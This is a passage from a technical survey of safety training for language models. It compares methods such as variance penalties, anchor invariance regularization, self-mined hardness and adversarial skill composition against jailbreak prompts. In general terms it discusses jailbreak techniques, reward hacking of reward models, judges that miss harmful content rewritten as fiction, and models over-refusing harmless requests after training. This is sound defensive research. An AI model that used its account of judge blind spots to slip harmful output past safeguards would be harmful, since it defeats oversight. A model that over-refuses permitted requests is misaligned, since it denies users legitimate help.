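| PPO without KL penalty | 58.2 / 16.5 | 65.8 / 8.4 | 40.1 / 4.8 | 46.3 / 32.2 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.4 / 25.9 | 38.7 / 25.8 | 29.5 / 6.7 | 34.1 / 17.7 |
| DPO | 29.6 / 29.5 | 30.5 / 26.5 | 33.2 / 13.9 | 30.4 / 21.5 |

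The method beat standard PPO with a KL penalty on all three tasks. On harmful prompts it only matched DPO, which is simpler and infers no groups. Zheng and colleagues report statistically significant differences from both, but they tested whether wins, ties and losses were equally common. A method that won and lost equally often could therefore get a significant result if it tied more often than it won or lost.

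The new model can also win without refusing. In one example about a petty theft, its response discusses when the theft would be easier before calling it illegal and unethical.

Zheng and colleagues compared the full method, and each of its two parts alone (the variance penalty and the adjusted KL penalty), with PPO with a KL penalty. On harmful prompts, the full method's lead (wins minus losses) was 14.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the variance penalty alone and 1.0 for the adjusted KL penalty alone. The adjusted KL penalty therefore helped mainly in combination with the variance penalty.

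On harmful prompts, using ten groups instead of two raised wins to 47.6% and reduced losses to 16.2%, which more than doubled the lead of wins over losses. But on summaries, that lead shrank from 16.4 to 7.3 points. Ten groups could in principle separate several kinds of failure, but the comparison measures only response quality, not what the groups contain.

Another test used harmful prompts from a different collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, and news articles in place of Reddit posts. The win rate was higher than on the original data in almost every comparison, but fell slightly for summaries against DPO and the model with fine-tuning only. This is some evidence that the gains carry over to new data. However, the test did not establish whether they carry over to new attack classes, and it did not measure over-refusal.

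### How a variance penalty can make a model worse

A penalty on differences between groups has a basic weakness, because a model can reduce the difference by doing worse on the better group instead of improving on the worse one. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, analyse this problem for a model that should respond to the same harmful intent in the same way however the user phrases it.

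They call each way of presenting an intent a context. Take two contexts, an "anchor" $a$, such as a multiple-choice question that a program can grade, and an "open" context $o$, such as a role-play prompt whose responses another model has to judge. Let $R_a$ and $R_o$ now stand for risk, the negative of the average reward, so lower is better. The average risk plus a variance penalty is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_a + R_o) + \tfrac{\lambda}{4}(R_a - R_o)^2$$

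and its gradient is

$$\nabla L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + \lambda(R_a - R_o)\big]\nabla R_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - \lambda(R_a - R_o)\big]\nabla R_o$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model fails on 10% of multiple-choice questions and 50% of role-play prompts. If these failure rates are the risks and $\lambda = 5$, then $\lambda(R_a - R_o) = -2$, so $\nabla R_a$ is multiplied by $-0.5$ and $\nabla R_o$ by $1.5$. Because training moves against the gradient, it pushes the role-play failure rate down, as intended, but also pushes the multiple-choice failure rate up.

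| Outcome | Multiple-choice failures | Role-play failures | Average risk | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Role-play improves | 10% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Multiple choice gets worse | 30% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Improving on role-play gives the lowest total of the three. But if the model can't easily improve there, it can still lower the total by failing on three times as many multiple-choice questions. The coefficient of $\nabla R_a$ turns negative once $\lambda$ exceeds 1 divided by the gap, which is 2.5 here. Wang and colleagues prove that, above this threshold, some direction always lowers the total while making the anchor worse, unless the two contexts' gradients are parallel or the anchor's gradient is zero.

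The same calculation applies to Zheng and colleagues' objective. With two groups of equal size, lowering the better group's return improves the objective once the gap between the groups exceeds $1/\beta$. This threshold is 100 at their chosen setting of $\beta = 0.01$, but only 1 at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 1$, the method did worse than PPO with a KL penalty on harmful prompts, winning 27.4% of comparisons and losing 36.9%. The result fits the calculation, although such a strong penalty could also disrupt training in other ways.

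Group DRO avoids this problem because lowering the better group's return doesn't raise the worst group's. Zheng and colleagues tried versions of group DRO and JTT that used their inferred groups. On harmful prompts, the group DRO version won 31.0% of comparisons against PPO with a KL penalty and lost 21.7%, while the JTT version won 32.1% and lost 20.1%. Both won and lost less often than the variance method.

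### Anchor invariance regularization

Wang and colleagues make the penalty one-sided. Their method, anchor invariance regularization (AIR), treats the anchor's current risk as a fixed target and applies the penalty only to the other contexts:

$$\Omega_{\text{AIR}} = \sum_{c \neq a} \big(R_c - \text{sg}[R_a]\big)^2, \qquad \nabla \Omega_{\text{AIR}} = \sum_{c \neq a} 2\,(R_c - R_a)\,\nabla R_c$$

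The stop-gradient operator, $\text{sg}$, makes the training algorithm treat $R_a$ as a constant. The penalty's gradient then has no $\nabla R_a$ term, so the penalty never directly pushes the model to do worse on the anchor. In the invented example, only the average risk acts directly on the multiple-choice failure rate, and it pushes that rate down. Performance on the anchor can still get worse indirectly, because all contexts share the same network.

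In practice, AIR adds a term to the training objective for each response $y_i$ to an open prompt $s_i$:

$$\lambda\,(\bar r_a - \bar r_o)\, r_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the response's reward, and $\bar r_a$ and $\bar r_o$ are the average rewards on the anchor and open prompts. When the open prompts have the lower average, the term makes responses with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely.

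When the open prompts have the higher average, the direction reverses. Wang and colleagues intend this as protection against reward hacking, assuming that an open prompt that outscores its anchor has probably fooled the judge. But a model may be better at refusing in ordinary prose than at answering multiple-choice questions. AIR would then discourage good refusals more strongly than harmful responses, because the refusals receive higher rewards. The small value of $\lambda$, 0.0008, limits this effect, and the main training objective still favours good refusals. AIR depends on the anchor being a trustworthy standard, so the higher-scoring of two inferred groups would be an unsuitable anchor, because its high scores could come from the reward model's errors.

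Wang and colleagues designed the contexts themselves. They took harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and wrote a set of prompts around each one, some in strict formats that a program can check and others using common jailbreak templates. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B on these sets together with moral dilemmas and mathematics problems. The base algorithms were GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt instead of using a critic, and a variant called GSPO. For the test on new data, they used different models and procedures to write the prompts.

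The table shows the safety results. "All variants" is the share of requests for which the model handled every version correctly.

| Training | Familiar data, single prompts | Familiar data, all variants | New data, single prompts | New data, all variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 96.9% | 71.2% | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| GRPO with variance penalty | 82.2% | 35.4% | 62.3% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with AIR | 98.5% | 84.6% | 88.2% | 60.8% |
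| GSPO | 97.0% | 70.2% | 70.6% | 16.7% |
| GSPO with variance penalty | 85.8% | 33.2% | 67.2% | 12.8% |
| GSPO with AIR | 99.8% | 98.1% | 93.1% | 63.7% |

AIR raised every score, while the ordinary variance penalty lowered them all. The penalty did much less harm in mathematics, where a program can grade most versions of a problem. With GRPO, the share of familiar problems solved in all variants fell only from 64.6% to 60.7%. This fits the explanation that the penalty lowers performance in reliable contexts to match unreliable ones. However, the scores pool anchors and open prompts, so they don't show directly on which of the two performance got worse.

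The percentages for new data correspond to 102 requests with an average of four versions each. By that count, the GRPO model failed on 110 of 408 prompts, across 88 of the 102 requests. Most requests had at least one version that failed, but usually no more than one or two, which suggests that failures depended more on the framing than on the request. With AIR, 48 failures remained, across 40 requests.

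A further experiment used a deliberately bad reward for open prompts, which gave full marks to any response containing a stock refusal phrase. The model learned to earn this reward under both GRPO and AIR. According to a stricter judge, its responses remained unsafe with GRPO but became safer with AIR. A small amount of reliable feedback can therefore compensate for a poor reward elsewhere, at least when designers have paired the two kinds of prompt.

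The safety scores include multiple-choice and similar questions, so they are not attack success rates. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, and while the mathematics results rule out a model that refuses everything, they don't rule out one that more often refuses harmless prompts that look sensitive. The new data test whether the training carries over to differently written prompts, not whether AIR can discover an attack class that its designers left out.

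### Difficulty levels and types of annotator

More recent work on inferred groups in this kind of training has the same limitation for safety, because its groups describe difficulty rather than attacks. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort mathematics problems into difficulty levels by how often the model has recently solved them, then use a form of group DRO to give more weight to the levels where its loss is high. A problem changes level only when its success rate passes the boundary by a set margin, so random variation doesn't keep moving it back and forth. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher than with GRPO in relative terms, depending on model size. The mathematics problems also have correct answers to check against, which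 refusal training usually lacks.

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025), the hidden groups are types of annotator. The method, EM-DPO, starts with $K$ copies of a model, one for each supposed type. It estimates the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$ from how well copy $k$ predicts that annotator's choices:

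$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice}_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \eta_l \prod_j P_l(\text{choice}_{ij})}$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the estimated share of annotators of type $k$. Each copy then trains on all the choices, weighted by these probabilities, and the two steps repeat. A final stage combines the copies into one model that minimizes the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is how much lower its reward is under the combined model than under its own best model.

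The paper also proves a limit similar to the one Lin and colleagues found for environments. If each annotator compares only one pair of responses, no amount of data can reveal the annotator types. For example, suppose half the annotators prefer detailed refusals and the other half prefer brief ones equally strongly. Across all annotators, each kind of refusal wins 50% of the time, as it would if nobody had a preference.

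Choices among three responses can distinguish these cases. If one type of annotator scores a detailed, a medium and a brief refusal at 2, 0 and −2, and the other type reverses the scores, the usual formula predicts that about 12% of all annotators choose the medium refusal, compared with 33% if nobody had a preference. Chidambaram and colleagues show that, under a linear reward model and some further conditions, choices among three options are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. Collecting several choices from the same annotator also helps, because knowing who made each choice is a form of side information.

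Inferring groups from refusal data could reveal that annotators disagree about whether a role-play framing matters, but it would not reveal an attack that all of them missed.

### Looking for errors in the reward

Other researchers look for features that a reward model wrongly favours. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), who also developed Evidential Alignment, penalize correlations between the reward and several such features at once, including length, tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Designers have to name the features, partly because labels for spurious features in preference data are hard to get.

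Two methods remove that requirement. *UNMASK* (2026) searches text datasets for simple patterns that predict the label. On RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences, it found known length and formatting biases without instructions to look for them. In one of the collection's six parts, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. This could mean either that no such pattern existed or that the search couldn't express it. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a reward model's own scores to generate responses that the model misjudges, and fine-tunes the model on them. This made two reward models more robust to altered responses on average.

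Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for these errors while the policy is training. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses, marked by whether they scored above or below average for their prompt. It looks for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to favour and describes it in words. A smaller model then checks every new response for the listed behaviours, and the training reward becomes

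$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise. The system, called Dynalize, drops a penalty once no sampled response triggers it.

In training for clinical counselling, Dynalize found 20 such behaviours without being given a list. Some concerned the content of replies, and others were superficial, such as opening with "Okay". The policy trained on the reward model alone opened about 60% of its replies this way by the end of training. More than 90% of its replies showed at least one of the 20 behaviours. Late in training, it averaged 3.39 on a separate counselling test, compared with 3.84 for Dynalize, despite having the higher reward. In creative writing, the corresponding scores were 56.0 and 60.8.

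Unlike Zheng and colleagues' classifier, Dynalize looks for failures among high-scoring responses and gives each one a description that a developer can check. But it is designed for habits that spread through many responses. Each check covers two responses to each of 16 prompts, and a new penalty requires evidence from at least two prompts. If a failure affects 1% of prompts and appears in both responses to each affected prompt, a single check has about a 1% chance of including at least two such prompts. Over 40 checks, roughly the number in the 200-step runs, the chance of this happening at least once is about 35%. For a failure that affects one prompt in a thousand, it is about 0.5%. A rare attack class would usually go unnoticed unless developers sampled many more responses or had another way to choose which ones to examine.

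## Fine-tuning a chat model on the prompts it fails

Sampling many responses to the same prompt makes a rare failure easier to find. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, did this to find the attack prompts that a chat model fails on most often, then trained the model further on those prompts. Their method is similar to JTT, but for refusal training.

### Measuring how hard each prompt is

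They took 5,000 attack prompts from WildJailbreak, a public dataset whose makers drew its techniques from real conversations. Each prompt wraps a harmful request in a role-play, a hypothetical scenario or a similar disguise. The model wrote $K = 64$ responses to each one. Three safety classifiers, known as judges (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3), labelled every response harmful or harmless, and the majority decided. The prompt's failure rate is then

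$$\text{hr}(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\text{at least two judges label response } i \text{ harmful}]$$

Gupta and colleagues ran the procedure on two small open-weight models from 2024.

| Result over 64 responses | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Never harmful | 2,607 prompts | 2,504 prompts |
| Sometimes harmful | 2,388 prompts | 2,488 prompts |
| Always harmful | 5 prompts | 8 prompts |

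Only the prompts in the middle row stay in the pool, because those in the first row have no failure to correct and those in the last row have no safe response to copy. For each remaining prompt, the researchers randomly picked one of the model's own safe responses as the training target. They then fine-tuned the model for one pass on the half of the prompts with the highest failure rates.

To be in the hardest half, a prompt had to produce at least 6 harmful responses out of 64 on the 8B model, or 8 on the 3B model. Most prompts in the pool produce harmful responses much less often than the hardest ones. The published distribution for the 8B model implies that the hardest half accounts for roughly 90% of all harmful responses in the pool.

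### Differences from Just Train Twice

In JTT, Liu and colleagues record only whether a first model gets each example right. The failure rate used in self-mined hardness carries more information because it distinguishes a prompt the model fails once in 64 attempts from one it fails 60 times. JTT repeats the examples the first model got wrong and keeps the rest of the training data, while self-mined hardness trains only on the chosen half. Self-mined hardness also continues training the same model, whereas JTT starts a new one.

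JTT takes the correct answers from the dataset's labels. Gupta and colleagues know from the dataset that each request is harmful, but they rely on the judges to decide which responses are acceptable.

Unlike JTT's errors on Waterbirds, the mined mistakes all go in one direction, and this difference matters most for the results. JTT's error set contains both waterbirds mistaken for landbirds and landbirds mistaken for waterbirds. The mined pool contains harmful requests that the model answered, but no harmless requests that it refused. Training on it therefore pushes the model to refuse more often, and no examples in the pool counteract this.

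### The cost in harmless requests

The table shows results on new prompts. Attack success is measured on WildJailbreak's test set. "Attack-like" prompts are harmless requests that use the same role-plays and scenarios as the attacks. The ranges cover results on two test sets of these prompts. The control model was trained on its own responses to ordinary harmless prompts.

| Training data | 8B: attack success | 8B: attack-like prompts refused | 8B: plain harmless prompts refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: attack-like prompts refused | 3B: plain harmless prompts refused |
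|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14–22% | 5.1% |
| Control | 12.8% | 28–32% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 18–28% | 4.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 80–84% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90–94% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 74–79% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91–92% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49–51% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66–72% | 19.0% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30–40% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52–55% | 13.7% |

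Training on failures alone cut attack success to between 1% and 3%, but the models then refused 74% to 94% of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The 3B model trained on the hardest half also refused more than half of plain harmless prompts. Refusals rose far less in the control models, so fine-tuning in general does not explain the increase. Some of the fall in attack success may have other causes, though, because the 3B control's rate fell to 11.8% without any attack prompts in training.

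In the mined data, the look of a jailbreak is a spurious cue, like the background in Waterbirds. Every prompt has it, and nearly every response is probably a refusal, so a model can fit the data by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal in safety training more generally to harmless cues of this kind.

The remedy in both papers is to add harmless prompts that contain the same cues. Gupta and colleagues alternated the mined prompts with an equal number of attack-like harmless ones, each paired with a response in which the model had complied. These are the "mixed" rows in the table. Mixing reduced refusals of attack-like harmless prompts to 30–51% on the 8B model and 52–72% on the 3B model, but attack success rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. The harmless prompts have to match the attacks fairly closely. In *Deactivating Refusal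 Triggers*, less similar prompts led to more refusals of harmless requests, but also fewer successful attacks.

Mixing left both models refusing more attack-like prompts than before any of this training. One possible reason is how the researchers chose the harmless prompts. They drew four responses to each prompt and discarded the prompts that the model refused all four times. For the 8B model, this removed about 9% of the prompts, the ones it refused most consistently. They then sampled at random from the rest, whereas a two-sided version of the method would favour harmless prompts with high refusal rates.

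The safety gains also depend on the test set. On WildGuardMix, a separate collection of attack prompts, the original 8B model had an attack success rate of 3.2%. The rate for the mixed versions was 2.9% with the hardest half and 4.4% with the random half, so the improvement on WildJailbreak barely carried over, if at all. The 3B model's rate fell from 6.5% to 1.8% with the hardest half and 3.8% with the random half.

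### Hardest half or random half

Without the harmless prompts, choosing the hardest half made little difference. Attack success was 1.0 point lower than with a random half on the 8B model and 0.2 points higher on the 3B model, where it was close to zero with either half. With the harmless prompts mixed in, attack success was lower with the hardest half than with a random half on both models, at 5.1% against 7.9% on the 8B model and 3.4% against 6.8% on the 3B model.

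Training on the hardest half also caused more over-refusal. The hardest-half version of the 8B model refused 49.0% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble attacks, compared with 30.0% for the random-half version. For the 3B model, the figures were 66.2% and 52.4%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier prompts in a random half help the model learn a finer distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

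Whether to choose the hardest half depends on how much worse it is to answer an attack than to refuse a harmless request. On the 8B model, choosing it prevents 2.8 more successes per 100 attacks but makes the model refuse 19.0 more of every 100 attack-like harmless prompts. If both kinds of prompt were equally common, answering an attack would have to be about seven times as bad as refusing a harmless request to justify the choice. On the 3B model, it would have to be about four times as bad. Harmless requests are probably more common in practice, which would raise both figures.

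### Other ways of ranking safety data

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) ranks training prompts by a model's internal activity instead of its failure rate. It studies reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. A small classifier uses the model's activations at each word to estimate how likely the model is to refuse. In poorly aligned models, this estimate rises while the model reasons about a harmful request, then drops sharply just before the answer. The method selects the examples with the largest drop for training.

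Fine-tuning on 700 of the 40,000 WildJailbreak examples reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 19.0% to 6.0% on one model and from 38.0% to 6.0% on another. Training on all 40,000 reduced it to 2.0% and 1.0%, and training on about 5,600 examples chosen with Llama Guard as the judge reduced it to 6.5% and 1.8%. The paper does not compare these selections with random ones of the same size. Small sets can be effective anyway, as in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), which reports strong robustness from 500 examples with its own training method.

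A large drop in the refusal score means the model recognized the request as harmful and answered anyway. If a new kind of attack keeps the model from recognizing the harm, the score never rises, so there is no drop to measure. This ranking would therefore tend to miss such attacks, but a failure rate based on responses could still reveal them.

Some evidence also supports starting with easy examples instead of hard ones. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used DPO to train models on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, moving gradually from easy to hard pairs. They called a pair easy if the model's own response before this training was closer in meaning to the safe one. Averaged over three models, the rate of harmful responses to prompts from other collections was 9.9%, compared with 23.5% for ordinary DPO. The success rate across five kinds of jailbreak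 was 20.9%, compared with 37.4%, and over-refusal was at or near zero.

These results don't contradict those of Gupta and colleagues, because Kumar and colleagues used all the pairs and mainly changed their order. They also started from models whose refusals had been deliberately removed. Still, their results show that there are ways to use a model's failures other than concentrating on the hardest examples.

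The largest improvements came in harm categories that were present in the training data but each made up less than 5% of the prompts. The rate of harmful responses fell from 29.7% to 7.5% in these categories, compared with 16.5% to 4.4% in the better-represented ones. These are similar relative reductions, about 75% and 73%, so the larger percentage-point drop in the rare categories mostly reflects their higher starting rate.

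Another option is to ignore failures when choosing data. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) selects examples that cover a wide range of safety-related features, so the selection doesn't depend heavily on one model's weaknesses.

### Rare failures and prompts that always succeed

If a prompt's true failure rate is $f$, it enters the mined pool only when the 64 responses include at least one harmful and one safe response. The probability of this is

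$$1 - (1-f)^{64} - f^{64}$$

At a failure rate of 1%, the chance that all 64 responses are safe is $0.99^{64} \approx 53\%$. A developer would need 299 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Even when sampling finds such a failure, the prompt is unlikely to affect training. It would need at least 6 harmful responses to reach the hardest half on the 8B model, and the chance of that is about 1 in 20,000. The failure could still matter in use, because someone who sends the same prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response. An attack class with many such prompts would be easier to notice. With ten in the pool, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.2%, though they would all rank near the bottom.

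More varied sampling can find rare failures with less computation. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, start many short responses to the same prompt, discard those that look redundant, and continue the rest. This method found about as many failures as large-scale random sampling with 8% to 29% of the computation. The unsafe responses it found also made better training data. Attack success was 24% after safety training on them, compared with 36% after training on unsafe responses from ordinary random sampling.

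Prompts that draw a harmful response in every sample also drop out of the pool. A model has probably had little training against a truly new class of attack, so prompts from that class might well be among those dropped. Gupta and colleagues lost only 5 and 8 prompts this way, but that number depends on the model and the number of samples. A prompt that draws a harmful response 90% of the time has a 43% chance of doing so in all of 8 samples, but only a 0.1% chance in all of 64.

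*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem on a much larger scale. GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt, so it gets no safety signal when all of them are unsafe. In the paper's tests on reasoning models, all eight responses were unsafe in half of the groups. The probability of getting a useful mix of safe and unsafe responses follows the formula above, with 8 in place of 64.

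The Beacon method also trains the model on a safe reference response for each harmful prompt, so the model can learn even when all its own responses are unsafe. On an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Beacon lowered the average of three harmful-response rates and one over-refusal rate from 39.1% to 6.3%, while GRPO alone lowered it to 16.1%. Beacon also treats harmless prompts differently, so the reference responses account for only part of the improvement.

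Gupta and colleagues propose a similar fix for the prompts they dropped. A safer model would write a response, the target model would rewrite it in its own words, and the judges would check the result. The safer model may not always be necessary. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that under some image-based attacks, none of 20 sampled continuations was adequately safe, but inserting a short safety reminder into the reasoning could produce one that was within two samples. A developer could try training the target model on such responses.

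The always-harmful prompts are also worth reading, whether or not the model trains on them. There are only 5 or 8 of them, so a person could check in minutes whether they share an unfamiliar technique. Gupta and colleagues don't report what these prompts contain, or what the hardest prompts in the pool have in common.

### When the judges are wrong

If the judges miss a kind of harmful response, the prompts that produce it look easier than they are and may leave the pool. Worse, a missed response can become the "safe" response that the model learns to give. Suppose a share $h$ of a prompt's responses are really harmful, the majority vote misses a share $m$ of those, and it never flags a safe response. The chance that the chosen target is harmful is then

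$$\frac{hm}{hm + (1-h)}$$

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) gives plausible values for $m$. WildGuard missed 2% of a sample of 50 harmful responses. It missed 12% after another model rewrote them as stories, although human annotators still considered all of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 did not have a higher miss rate on the stories, but it wrongly flagged more safe responses. The table uses WildGuard's two miss rates as examples.

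| True failure rate of the prompt | Chance of a harmful target if judges miss 2% | Chance of a harmful target if judges miss 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 15.3% | 51.9% |
| 99% | 66.4% | 92.2% |

The risk is greatest for the hardest prompts, which the method trains on first. Even a prompt that always elicits a harmful response might not be dropped. If the judges had an independent 2% chance of missing each harmful response, they would have a 73% chance of missing at least one in 64. After a miss, the prompt would enter the pool near the top of the ranking, with a harmful response as its target. The judges flagged every response to the 5 and 8 dropped prompts, but other prompts that always elicit harmful responses may have stayed in.

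A majority vote should miss fewer harmful responses than the weakest judge, but only if the judges make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. When all the others were wrong about a response, the remaining judge usually was too. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The sample was unusually difficult because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The study therefore provides more evidence about false alarms than about misses.

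False alarms by the judges could explain part of the hardest half's advantage in the mixed results. If the judges wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, about 47% of the prompts that never really fail would have at least one flagged response and enter the pool. Almost all of these prompts would be in the easier half, so the random half would contain more of them than the hardest half.

Role-play is especially difficult because the judges disagree with people about what counts as harmful. In *MUSE* (2026), WildGuard agreed only moderately with human labels on conversations in which an attacker keeps trying over several turns. WildGuard disagreed with the study's main judge mostly about partial answers presented as fiction or role-play, both of which are common in WildJailbreak's prompts.

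The final test cannot reveal these errors because Gupta and colleagues measured attack success with the same three judges that chose the training data. If all three judges miss a type of harmful response, it counts as safe at every stage. Having people check a sample of the responses, especially those chosen as targets for the hardest prompts, would give a better estimate of the effect of these errors.

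### Attacks outside the pool

Reweighting cannot add an attack class to the training data if the pool has no prompts from it. JTT's upweighting multiplies a group's original share of the data, so a share of zero stays zero. Ranking by failure rate has the same limit, because it can only rank prompts that are in the pool.

More sophisticated weighting does not change this. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, use a method called WARDEN to focus safety training on difficult examples. It repeatedly adjusts the numbers that represent each prompt inside the model to make a harmful response more likely, and trains the model to resist. It also gives training example $i$, with loss $L_i$, the weight

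$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big(L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big(L_j/(\lambda+\kappa)\big)}$$

WARDEN's weights make the average loss as large as possible without moving too far from equal weighting. A smaller value of $\lambda+\kappa$ puts more weight on the examples with the highest losses. WARDEN measures the distance from equal weighting with a divergence that becomes infinite if any weight falls outside the training examples, a fact Zhang and colleagues use in their proof. They acknowledge that emphasizing hard examples doesn't guarantee protection against substantially different attacks.

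WARDEN often helps against known attacks. With one base method, it reduced average attack success on Mistral-7B from 44.1% to 20.6%. But allowing the weights to move further from equal eventually increased attack success, perhaps because training then concentrated on too few examples. WARDEN can also make a model refuse harmless requests. One version of Llama-3-8B resisted every attack in the test, but its score on 40 simple harmless requests fell from 100% to 65%.

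Safety training can still carry over to attacks outside the pool, as in Brito and colleagues' held-out tests. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, a model trained on several kinds of jailbreak resisted two unfamiliar attack methods better than one trained only on WildJailbreak. One of these methods, TAP, resembles PAIR, which was in the broader training set. That set was also larger, so variety may not be the only reason for the improvement. But weighting can only change which attacks in the pool the model learns from most.

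*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) expands an existing prompt collection before reinforcement learning by attacking the model and adding prompts that the model handles badly. It also mixes in harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness, which gave a better balance between safety and refusals than training on harmful prompts alone.

In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a single model writes attacks and learns to resist them. The system stores successful attacks, replays them later in training, and removes them once the model resists them reliably. It balances replaying failures known to be serious against replaying those it has rarely tried, so it can select an unusual attack even before that attack has a high failure rate. Training is no longer limited to a fixed list of prompts, but new attacks still start from a fixed dataset of harmful goals, and the model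 can only learn to resist techniques it can generate.

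## Treating new attacks as combinations of known techniques

Upweighting cannot help with an attack class that is missing from the training pool, so a developer who wants to prepare for one has to create examples without knowing what they should look like. This can work only if new attacks have something in common with old ones. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of techniques from earlier attacks. They call these techniques adversarial skills.

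If the Waterbirds training set had no images of waterbirds on land, someone could still make them by pasting its waterbirds onto its land backgrounds. The corresponding parts of a jailbreak are techniques such as role-play or encoding. If the hypothesis holds, designers of safety data need to cover the techniques and a good variety of their combinations, but they don't need to list every attack class.

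### Building the dictionary

Dabas and colleagues analysed 32 papers on attacks published between November 2022 and November 2024. Their automated pipeline compared harmful requests with their jailbreak versions and listed the skills used to turn one into the other, such as giving the request an academic purpose. This produced 16,901 skills, many of them variations on the same trick. They used sparse dictionary learning to compress these into about 397 "primitives", and a language model wrote a readable description of each.

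Dictionary learning represents each item as a vector, a list of numbers, and looks for a small set of building blocks from which it can approximately rebuild all the vectors. It is "sparse" because each item may use only a few blocks. A standard objective, adapted from the one for images that Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025) give in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure*, is

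$$\min_{D,\, z_1, \dots, z_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \|x_i - D z_i\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z_i\|_1 \Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for skill $i$, the columns of $D$ are the building blocks, and $z_i$ holds the weights, which are how much of each block the skill uses. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second sums the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The columns of $D$ need a limit on their length, or the algorithm could shrink every weight by making the blocks longer.

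Suppose the vectors have four coordinates and the dictionary has three blocks, for role-play, encoding and claimed authority. The blocks point along the first three coordinates. With $\lambda = 0.2$, each weight is the matching coordinate minus 0.1, or zero if the coordinate is less than 0.1. The table shows two new techniques.

| New technique | Weights on the three blocks | Reconstruction | Share of squared length lost |
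|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5, 0.05, 0) | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.4, 0, 0) | 2% |
| (0.3, 0, 0, 0.9) | 0.2, 0, 0 | (0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 91% |

The dictionary explains the technique in the top row well, as role-play with some encoding. The error for the other technique is large because that technique depends mainly on something that no block contains.

To test the hypothesis, Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary only from attacks that appeared before 15 August 2024 and used it to rebuild the skills in later ones. According to *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, each later skill needed only about five to seven primitives on average. Building the dictionary from more attacks improved the reconstructions, but the gains eventually levelled off. The researchers interpret this as a sign that attacks are becoming less novel.

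### Training on combinations

Their training method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), picks primitives from the dictionary, rewrites a harmful request using several of them at once, and trains the model on the results. It made two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, more robust to attacks from after the cutoff, including multi-turn attacks, while over-refusal stayed low. The ASCoT model also resisted most attack families better than OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, with a similar rate of over-refusal. Covering more skills improved robustness in a way that adding more data alone did not, and training on combinations of more skills helped against more complex attacks.

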